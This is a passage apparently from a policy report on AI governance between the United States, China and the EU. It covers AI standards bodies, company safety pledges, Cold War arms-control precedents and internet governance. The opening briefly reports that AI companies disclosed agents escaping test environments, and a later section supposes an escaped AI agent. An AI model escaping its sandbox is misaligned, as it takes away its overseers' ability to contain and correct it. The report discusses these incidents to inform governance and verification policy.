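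This is probably the best example of a shared American and Chinese norm that did not require a deal between the two governments. But the auditor checks how a company manages risk, not whether a particular model is safe, and a certified company's procedures may still fail. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates, and both disclosed in 2026 that their agents had escaped from test environments.

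### When a European standard gains legal force

An international standard has no special legal status in the EU. For the AI Act, the Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for a standard that covers part of the law. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts it and national bodies vote. The Commission then checks the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard get a legal presumption of compliance only after that reference is published.

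In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, by April 2025. The two organisations missed that deadline. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to speed up the work, aiming to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses.

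ISO/IEC 42001 has already become a European standard. JTC 21 sent it out for comment in November 2025 (iTeh, *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*), and Slovenia published its national edition in May 2026 (iTeh, *Information technology*, 2026). Adoption does not give it legal force under the EU AI Act. JTC 21 is writing a separate quality management standard because ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation pursue its own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect the health, safety and rights of other people.

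These standards also mainly cover high-risk uses such as hiring, not frontier models. The code of practice covers frontier models until European standards exist. A future standard could draw on the code, and other countries could then adopt the same text through ISO. This route to a common rule would be slow, but all three powers already take part in ISO.

### Who has influence in the committees

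American organisations have a strong position in SC 42. ISO lists the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) as the subcommittee's secretariat. ANSI's *U.S. Participation in ISO Activities* (2025) gives a technology industry association's address for the body that runs the American delegation to the parent committee. Companies such as Microsoft and IBM can therefore shape the American position before foreign delegates see it.

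Chinese companies also have influence. Wael Diab, who has chaired SC 42 since its early days, worked for Huawei when he took the post, and the committee held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018. But the state has a larger role in setting standards in China than in the United States. Xinhua's *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2024) reported that the industry ministry set up its own AI standards committee in December 2024. The ministry oversees the committee directly.

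European companies have an advantage in JTC 21, but American companies also take part through their European offices. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of the committee in *Bias baked in* (2025) and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies and only 9% from civil society. The group's views may have biased its count, but the figures are easy to believe because attending years of meetings is expensive. Consumer groups and trade unions can read and comment on SC 42's drafts but can't vote.

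European companies have also tried to influence the law directly. Euronews (2025) reported that in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. Mistral still signed the code of practice the same month, so a company can support a common standard and want more time before the law applies. The companies later got part of what they wanted for high-risk uses.

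### Whether companies keep their promises

If company consensus is to set the standard, the companies have to follow it. Researchers have checked this in three ways, mostly before 2026.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the Biden administration. They used a detailed rubric for each promise and based the scores on what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little above half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

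The method measures disclosure, so a company with excellent security that said nothing about it would score zero. But outsiders can't tell that company from one with poor security, and neither could a foreign government deciding whether to rely on a pledge. None of the 16 companies was Chinese.

The Seoul commitments offer a simpler test, because companies promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 companies with published frameworks, out of 20 signatories. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one.

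Publishing a framework doesn't guarantee that a company will keep its other promises. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. No institution had the power to settle the dispute or impose a penalty.

The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 *AI Safety Index* compared American and Chinese companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence on more than 30 indicators in six areas, and a panel of experts used it to grade the companies.

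| Company | Country | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | C |
| xAI | United States | D |
| Z.ai | China | D |
| Meta | United States | D |
| DeepSeek | China | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− |

The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, so it may grade harshly. It also looked at general safety practices as well as pledges. Even so, the Chinese companies did about as well as Meta and xAI. The wider gap was between the top three companies and everyone else.

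The index may also underrate Chinese companies, because they must submit safety assessments to their regulator but don't have to publish them. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* asks whether Chinese pledges are a real commitment or mostly talk. Published test results would help answer that, and CAICT promised disclosure in July 2025.

### How much power companies showed in 2026

Company leaders had unusual access to heads of government in 2026. On 17 June the chiefs of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral joined the G7 leaders for a working lunch in Évian. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies, but OpenAI's Sam Altman told the leaders not to cede their responsibilities "to AI labs like mine".

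The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that the lunch produced no binding commitments. According to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), a source told CNBC that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted to exclude China from cooperation on access to models and trade in chips. A standards body on those terms would do little for agreement with China, because it would reflect the consensus of companies on only one side of the race.

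American policy already relies heavily on the companies' consent. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most advanced models before release, but ruled out a licensing requirement. Tanner and colleagues note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let CAISI evaluate models before release, and that Anthropic and OpenAI made similar agreements in 2024. The five companies could turn these separate agreements into a common American practice without a new law.

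In late November, Anthropic went further than any pledge required. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Other companies would continue their work, and Anthropic would continue its smaller experiments.

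A joint delay would have more effect, but the companies might not be legally free to agree on one. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a shared promise to hold back models could look like such an agreement even if the motive was safety. Governments may have to grant an exemption or order the delay themselves.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI showed that close rivals can cooperate on an urgent danger. They announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld their methods and did not name the algorithms. Both decided to move their systems to newer, unaffected standards by the middle of 2027, which sets an example for other companies.

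The two companies first told the US government, which then briefed Britain. It is not publicly known whether anyone warned China or the EU in advance, although Chinese and European banks may use the same algorithms. Withholding the details was probably right, since they would help attackers everywhere. But because two American companies and their government decided who would learn what and when, the other powers may see little difference between this kind of company leadership and American leadership.

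### Self-interest, enforcement and the state

Critics object that companies will write rules that suit themselves. A large developer may support expensive tests because a smaller competitor can't afford them, or prefer a technical standard to a law that would make it liable for harm. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) called the Évian proposal "obviously self-serving" but recommended that the G7 accept it, with governments and civil society added to the process and real enforcement afterwards.

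Two financial bodies could serve as templates. The Financial Action Task Force sets rules against money laundering and can blacklist countries that ignore them. The Basel Committee agrees on how much capital banks should hold, and national regulators enforce its rules. Companies contribute expertise to such standards, but officials make the decisions. The United States, China and European institutions belong to both bodies, so all three have accepted shared standards in a field where each protects its own industry. But bank capital is easier to measure than the risk from an AI model.

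Supporters can reply that self-interest also gives companies a reason to keep some promises. A developer that has a serious accident could lose customers and face new laws, and large customers can refuse to buy from a supplier without a certificate. These pressures work best when customers bear the damage. A bank will pay for a model that keeps its data safe, but it has less reason to pay for tests that protect people in another country.

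Companies also can't always act independently of their governments. According to GZERO Media, Bremmer now describes a "fusion" of technology companies' power with state power. Chinese companies depend on official approval, and an American order of June 2026 required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A company that promised never to allow certain military uses might therefore have to break its promise or lose its largest customer.

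Governments can also cut the links that a shared standard depends on. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and the United States put it on a trade blacklist the following January. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling its services to companies under Chinese control. Four American companies created the Frontier Model Forum, where developers exchange safety information. American and Chinese developers therefore have few private places to compare what went wrong in their tests.

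A government can keep such contacts open, as Washington did with Huawei. After it blacklisted the company in 2019, some American engineers held back in standards meetings that Huawei attended, because sharing technical information there might have broken the law. In June 2020 the Commerce Department issued a rule that allowed them to share it. Washington would give up little by granting a similar exemption for AI safety tests. The exemption could let American companies respond to CAICT's July 2026 proposal that organisations worldwide pool their methods for evaluating models.

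### The Tech Accord as a precedent

Technology companies have tried before to lead governments towards an international agreement. In *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a treaty to protect civilians from state cyberattacks in peacetime. Governments would agree not to attack technology companies or critical infrastructure, and to report software flaws to the makers instead of keeping them as weapons. An independent organisation would investigate attacks and name the states responsible. Smith wanted the technology industry to act as a neutral "Digital Switzerland".

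In April 2018, Microsoft and 33 other companies, including Facebook, Cisco and Nokia, signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. They promised to protect customers everywhere and not to help governments attack innocent civilians and businesses. Membership later passed 150. But the first signatories did not include Google, Amazon, Apple or any Chinese company, and the Accord had no penalties for members that broke these promises.

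Governments never adopted Smith's convention. Later in 2018 France launched the Paris Call, a non-binding statement on security in cyberspace that many companies and governments supported. The United States joined in 2021, but China did not. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a different treaty, on cybercrime. The Tech Accord's members had objected that it would expand surveillance and endanger security researchers.

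The Tech Accord's members could agree on how to treat their own customers, but they could not make states give up cyberattacks. AI companies have more control over AI than those members had over cyberattacks, because they build the models and can decide not to release one. They have also brought a few Chinese developers into a shared pledge, which the Accord did not manage at its launch. But any standard limiting how armies or intelligence services use those models would depend on governments, as Smith's convention did.

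## What the record of arms control shows

Governments have agreed to limit their own weapons before, sometimes while preparing to use them on each other. From 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a long series of arms control agreements. One allowed each side's inspectors to watch the other destroy its missiles. The Soviet Union also signed an agreement to give up biological weapons, but then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Two theories from political science help explain the difference, and both have implications for AI.

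### When inspectors see too much

Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should usually be able to find a deal that leaves each as safe as before for less money. Such deals are rare, and the usual explanation is fear of secret cheating. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this explanation is incomplete, because a government can always prove its good faith by letting inspectors in. But inspectors also see things that a rival could use in an attack. Anyone who can search a base for banned missiles, for example, can also tell an air force where to bomb it.

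Their argument has four steps:

1. Monitoring has to catch cheating often enough that cheating doesn't pay.
2. Monitoring must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would gain more by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal.
3. If satellites and spies can meet the first condition by themselves, the two sides can do without inspectors.
4. If they can't, a deal needs some level of inspection that meets both conditions. Where no such level exists, the arms race goes on.

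A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, illustrates this. Suppose a secret weapons project costs 1, has a 20% chance of success before the next check and is worth 40 if it succeeds. Cheating then gains 0.2 × 40 − 1, or 7, on average. The cheater loses the benefits of the deal, worth 10, if the project succeeds, because the weapon then becomes known, or if monitors catch the project before it is finished. If *t* is the chance that they catch an unfinished project, the expected loss is 10 × (0.2 + 0.8*t*), or 2 + 8*t*. Cheating is no longer worthwhile when *t* reaches 62.5%. For a weapon worth only 20, the gain falls to 3 and a *t* of 12.5% is enough.

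Suppose the inspected state would feel unsafe once monitoring could catch more than half of unfinished projects. It could accept a deal on the lesser weapon but not on the greater one, so the weapons that governments most want to limit are often the hardest to limit.

The naval treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930) had no inspectors, because battleships took years to build in open yards, where spies could easily count them. The same powers failed to limit armies and aircraft. Those limits would have required inspections, and British officials feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies Britain had.

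Iraq is the most painful example. Saddam Hussein had suspended his banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors, who needed to search his palaces and question the office that ran his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

Coe and Vaynman do not discuss AI, but a register of AI chips would involve the same trade-off, because a rival could also use it to pick targets.

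### Which technologies governments can limit

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) identifies two features of a technology that make this trade-off better or worse. The first is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely armies and industries use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might learn.

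They then classified 24 weapons technologies. Some of these changed over time, which made 29 cases.

| Type of technology | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart, narrow use | Long-range rockets after 1970, early satellites | Agreements in both cases |
| Hard to tell apart, narrow use | Nuclear and chemical technology | Agreements in three of six cases |
| Easy to tell apart, wide use | Warships, aircraft, tanks | Agreements in all 16 cases, though victors imposed three of them on defeated countries |
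| Hard to tell apart, wide use | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites after 1970 | One agreement in five cases, without verification |

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the last group, which they call the "dead zone". A military AI system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, so inspectors would have to examine the code. Armies and companies will use AI for almost everything, so the code could reveal a great deal. They suggest that governments regulate what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but concede that other countries could then respond only after the damage was done.

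The evidence for the dead zone is thin. It consists of five cases, including motor vehicles, which few governments probably wanted to ban.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to superintelligence, applies both theories. It agrees that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work, but is much more hopeful about a limit on developing superintelligence. Such a project would need enormous data centres, unlike most civilian AI work, and no army or industry can depend on a system that doesn't exist yet. This is the best theoretical argument for a narrow treaty, but it has two weaknesses. The largest data centres already train and run the models that companies sell. Training efficiency has also been rising several-fold a year, and the paper concedes in a footnote that more efficient training could make control harder.

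A technology can also move from one group to another. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union launched satellites and warheads with the same rockets from similar pads. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections.

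Governments could try to create a similar separation in AI by requiring companies to train their largest models at sites that do no military work and serve no customers. The companies would lose money because they could no longer switch the same chips between training and serving customers, but inspectors would have much less to see.

### The hotline and the rules at sea

The superpowers began with the agreement that required the least of them. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages. In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments signed a memorandum that set up a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, with a radio circuit as backup. The memorandum limited no weapons and required no inspectors, but it made each government responsible for keeping its end of the line working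 and delivering messages promptly to its leader. Operators tested the link every hour.

The hotline's first serious use came in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and American carriers sent aircraft towards it. Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to explain the flights to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. Soviet officers might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

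The published texts on the AI incident channel contain nothing like the 1963 duty to deliver messages, which would be easy to copy.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 went further by setting rules of behaviour. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships had shadowed, blocked and sometimes hit each other. The two navies promised to keep clear of each other's formations, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at passing ships, and to give several days' notice of exercises that might endanger shipping. They also agreed to meet every year to review complaints.

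Neither side needed inspectors, because every breach happened in front of the other side's crew. Collisions became rarer but did not stop. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The agreement survived that and the much worse political crises of the early 1980s, probably because naval officers ran it and had a personal interest in avoiding collisions.

This is the nearest precedent for what Vaynman and Volpe recommend. An equivalent for AI might forbid either country from using AI agents against the other's hospitals or power grids, and have technical staff meet yearly. It would be harder to keep, though, because the victim of a cyberattack may spend weeks finding out who was responsible, whereas a captain can see which ship hit his.

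### Missiles that satellites could count, and missiles they couldn't

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, later reduced to one. The other, the main product of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Each side used its own satellites to check the other's compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. A joint commission dealt with complaints.

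Vaynman's two papers explain the success of SALT differently. In the earlier one, she and Coe credit better satellites. In the later one, she and Volpe credit the new differences between military and civilian rockets, and note that American intelligence analysts mentioned those differences in 1971. Both developments probably helped.

The launcher freeze also left warheads unlimited, because satellites could count silos but not the warheads on each missile. Both countries then fitted their missiles with several warheads each, and the number of warheads rose by thousands. A limit on only the first stage of AI training would similarly encourage developers to do more of the training in later stages.

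In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) distinguishes three aims of arms control (disarmament, stability and advantage) and shows that the Nixon administration pursued all of them in the missile defence treaty. American sceptics who suspect that China wants AI talks for its own benefit are therefore probably right, but both parties to that treaty, one of the best-known in arms control, also signed partly for their own benefit.

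The missile defence treaty lasted 30 years, with one major violation. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. Moscow denied the breach for six years, then admitted it and agreed to take the radar down. The United States left the treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 was harder to verify because it banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, many of which were carried on trucks that could be hidden from satellites. In the first round of talks, the Americans proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time, but Moscow refused. American officials eventually realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either.

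In the second round, the Americans made a narrower offer, under which inspectors would watch the gates of one missile plant in each country. A sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Mikhail Gorbachev's government also concluded that the Soviet military's secrecy hid incompetence more than strength. In a later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that political changes inside a country can make arms control possible, according to the New Books Network. Gorbachev's rise fits that argument well.

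Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and inspections continued until 2001. In 2014, Washington publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and in 2019 it left the treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, complains that Washington is slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the process of arms control. Five years was a slow response, but by then the treaty had removed a whole class of missiles from Europe for about a quarter of a century. An analysis in War on the Rocks argues more generally that people often misunderstand the effects of violations.

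The gate sensor is a good model for monitoring AI because the missile treaty succeeded only after negotiators stopped demanding to see everything. A similar device for AI would tell inspectors whether a data centre had broken a limit and nothing else. No such device is ready.

### One ban without inspectors and one with them

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, but it had no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

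The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and soon afterwards expanded its germ weapons programme inside Biopreparat, an apparently civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Western intelligence services learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

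Negotiators later spent years drafting a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying that inspections would put its defence work and its companies' secrets at risk without reliably catching cheats. These objections correspond to Coe and Vaynman's two conditions, neither of which the draft met.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a reason to worry about an unverified ban on dangerous AI. A laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons, and a company that trains chatbots looks much like one that trains dangerous AI. The Soviet case also supports protecting whistleblowers, since a defector revealed what satellites had missed, though some 15 years late.

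Supporters of a treaty can point instead to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Its members must declare their stocks and relevant factories, and an organisation in The Hague sends inspectors to check these declarations. Chemical companies helped design the rules and won the right to cover equipment that would reveal trade secrets. Members have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. The United States finished last, in July 2023.

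The Chemical Weapons Convention has been weakest at dealing with undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013, but international investigators found that its forces used chemical weapons several times afterwards. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but none has ever done so. A similar power in an AI treaty might also go unused, particularly if the suspect were China or the United States.

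Inspecting a chemical factory puts commercial secrets at risk but few military ones, because the civilian industry is huge while chemical weapons have only a small role in armed forces. Inspecting a major AI data centre could expose both kinds of secret, a difference that Vaynman and Volpe consider important.

### China's record

Most of these cases involve Moscow. China's experience with crisis communication is shorter and less encouraging. In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministries signed a maritime agreement to hold yearly meetings on safety at sea and in the air. Unlike the 1972 US-Soviet naval agreement, it set no rules for how ships and aircraft should behave when they met.

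On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would not take his calls. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

The United States and China set up a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008 and agreed on rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014 and 2015. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China declined, and its defence ministry later said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a call. The two countries' chief diplomats still met in Munich two weeks later.

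Many analysts think Chinese officers stay silent because they can't speak before the leadership has decided on a position. Chinese strategists also argue that crisis lines make it safer for American forces to operate close to China, which they want to discourage. In both cases China used silence to show displeasure over a sovereignty dispute.

China would often want to know about an escaped AI agent, but it might still refuse a call if the incident happened during a crisis over Taiwan. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited the island, Beijing suspended several military channels, including the maritime talks, and they resumed only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. The AI channel would be safer if it were run by technical staff with standing permission to acknowledge a notice. If it depends on a telephone call between ministers, either government can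 suspend it to make a point.

China has been equally reluctant to discuss its nuclear weapons. In his first term, Trump proposed limits covering the United States, Russia and China, and Chinese officials replied that the two larger nuclear powers should cut first. China has roughly 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have several thousand. In mid-November, Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) still described Beijing as resisting a three-way treaty.

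The last limits on American and Russian nuclear arsenals ended in February 2026, when New START expired. The treaty had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Russia suspended its part in the checks in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but see little agreement on what should follow.

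China's position has moved a little since then. After Xi's visit in September, Trump again called for arms control talks among the United States, Russia and China, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war, according to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The Arms Control Association published *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) in December.

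Discussing risk does not bind a country to limits, and China has made no known written commitment to cap its warheads. It has taken much the same position on AI.

### Locks, laboratories and scientists' meetings

The superpowers also helped each other keep nuclear weapons safe. In the early 1960s American engineers developed electronic locks, called permissive action links, that prevent anyone from setting off a weapon without a code. American officials made sure Moscow heard about the idea, because a rogue Soviet officer with a bomb would threaten the United States too. It is unclear how much the American example influenced the locks the Soviet Union later used.

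The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared such exchanges in a 2024 study, summarised in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). He found that success depended on the complexity of the technology and on trust. A country can pass on a simple idea in a speech, but more complex safety systems require engineers to work together closely, and each side may learn how the other's weapons work.

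After the Soviet Union collapsed, American engineers worked closely with Russian ones to secure warheads and nuclear material. American and Chinese weapons laboratories also began exchanges in the 1990s, but these ended after a 1999 congressional report accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Joint research on AI alignment could easily end the same way. Exchanging designs for AI tests would probably survive more distrust, because it is closer to sharing the idea behind a safeguard than the details of how it works.

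Scientists often carried ideas between the two sides. Their best-known meetings were the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash and brought together researchers from both blocs. Pugwash and its co-founder, Joseph Rotblat, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Admirers credit the meetings with preparing the 1963 test ban and persuading Soviet scientists that missile defences would feed the arms race.

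Historians disagree about how much this mattered. As late as June 1967, Kosygin angrily rejected the American case against missile defence, but five years later his government signed a treaty limiting it. Scientists may have changed minds in Moscow during those years, but Soviet leaders also had a plain interest in stopping an American system that might have worked better than theirs. Soviet participants needed official permission to attend, so they may sometimes have repeated what their government already wanted to say.

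In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, the Finnish Institute of International Affairs credits expert communities with much of the knowledge behind nuclear safeguards and hopes for the same in AI. A more sceptical article in *Foreign Affairs*, summarised in ThinkTankWeekly's *Strange Stability* (2026), concludes that Cold War scientists had less influence on nuclear decisions than people commonly believe. The influence of the meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists since 2023 is similarly uncertain.

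### How far the nuclear analogy goes

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison usually object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology while AI is useful for almost everything. Hatz replies that the comparison can be valuable even where the two differ, because failed nuclear policies are also warnings. One example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Beijing would see a freeze on AI training in much the same way.

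Crisis lines and advance notice carry over best to AI, because they don't depend on what the technology is. Limits on large, visible objects carry over in part, since data centres are easier to find than mobile missiles. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) saw important similarities in verification, including the need to protect secrets and to count dual-use items across a whole country. He also expected governments to accept less costly checks for AI, because they gave its dangers a lower priority. That priority may be changing after the events of 2026.

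Other parts of the nuclear record transfer badly:

- **Copying.** Inspectors who watch a missile being cut up know that it is gone. No inspector can confirm that a company has deleted every copy of a model.
- **Measurement.** *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can repeat. Researchers have no comparable way to look inside a model and agree on what it might do.
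- **Speed.** The SALT negotiators took 30 months to reach their 1972 agreements. AI training is becoming more efficient so quickly that a limit on computing power could be out of date before anyone signed it.

Private companies make AI, whereas governments made the bomb. Critics often raise this difference too, but it is less serious, because private companies also make most of the world's chemicals, and governments required them to declare their plants and admit inspectors.

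The proposal for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check civilian nuclear plants, depends heavily on the analogy between AI and nuclear technology. Vaynman and Volpe explain that countries accept those inspectors partly because a reactor reveals little about the rest of an economy or an army. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but only nuclear ones. West Germany also gained by proving to Moscow that it had no bomb. An AI company would have many more secrets to protect, and governments have not agreed on what it should have to prove.

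In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) still thinks the Cold War is the right guide, though he calls the comparison "admittedly imperfect". He likens the American lead in AI to the US nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. He fears that China might move against Taiwan, the source of the most advanced chips, before America could use its lead in AI. He wants Washington and Beijing to agree on arms control and to stop the spread of models as powerful as Claude Mythos.

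Ferguson concedes that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up, but argues that China should discuss them now because it is vulnerable. China's long refusal to discuss its smaller nuclear arsenal suggests otherwise. His plan to stop the spread of powerful models also depends on Chinese companies no longer publishing their models' weights.

*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's CISAC, warns that comparing AI with nuclear war encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. The National Institute for Public Policy accepts the comparison but expects China to sign an AI agreement and cheat while American companies obey the law, as Germany cheated after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union did in the Cold War.

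The Soviet germ weapons programme is good reason to take that warning seriously. The German example is less convincing, because Coe and Vaynman found that British and French officials believed the Allied inspections in Germany had worked, and that the British began to worry about German compliance as the Allies withdrew their inspectors in the 1920s.

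## What the record of internet governance shows

Companies, universities and volunteers built most of the internet, much as companies are building AI, whereas governments owned the weapons covered by the Cold War treaties. Countries have argued about the internet in two largely separate sets of talks. One is about who runs the network, including who writes the technical rules that let computers exchange data and who keeps the central list of addresses. The other is about how states may behave on the network, particularly whether they may hack each other. The United States, the EU and China have worked together far better on running the network than on state behavior.

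### How engineers agree without voting

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which began in 1986, writes many of the internet's protocols, the shared rules computers follow when exchanging data. No law requires anyone to use these protocols. The IETF has no members or national delegations. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, although many of the active engineers work for companies such as Cisco, Google and Huawei.

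The IETF's engineers aim for "rough consensus". In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, Resnick (2014) illustrates the method with a group choosing between two data formats. A chair who asks whether everyone is happy with the first format will hear many complaints, and even more about the second. Resnick recommends asking instead who could not live with the first format, and why. The group then either fixes the problem or explains why it is tolerable. If someone still objects after the group has honestly examined the point, the chair can declare rough consensus, and the objector can appeal.

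A chair may ask people to hum for or against an idea to gauge opinion in the room. Nobody counts the hums, because reasons matter more than numbers. A hundred supporters are not enough if five objectors have found a fault that nobody has answered, and five supporters with a technical argument can prevail over a crowd of objectors without one.

The IETF also wants "running code", meaning that a protocol should work in practice before anyone trusts the design. Rivals can settle many disputes this way because a test often shows who is right. A company that dislikes the result may ignore it, but its equipment might then fail to connect to everyone else's, which is a strong penalty that no government has to impose.

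### A free standard against an official one

In the 1980s the internet's main protocols, TCP/IP, had an official rival in Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of standards from ISO and other international bodies. Almost every government opposed the internet and regarded it as a non-standard American technology, according to Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015). European authorities steered public buyers towards OSI. Even the US government, whose defence department had paid for TCP/IP, began requiring OSI in its new networks in 1990. But representatives of the computer industry, not only governments, helped to design OSI, as IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* recounts.

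TCP/IP won anyway. Lecture notes from the University of West Bohemia give two reasons. TCP/IP came free with a version of Unix that universities widely used, while the OSI committees wrote long specifications before anyone had built the software. Chiappa (2013), in *OSI*, an email about the period, put more weight on TCP/IP's head start. People join a network to reach other people, so a larger network attracts more of them.

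These explanations are compatible, and they suggest that an official AI standard won't succeed just because the major powers endorse it. They also suggest that whoever gives away useful software has an advantage in setting standards. In AI, that is now mostly Chinese companies, which release open-weight models that developers around the world can build on. If most developers start from those models, the models' weak safeguards could become standard too, even if no standards body adopts them.

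### Who keeps the list of addresses

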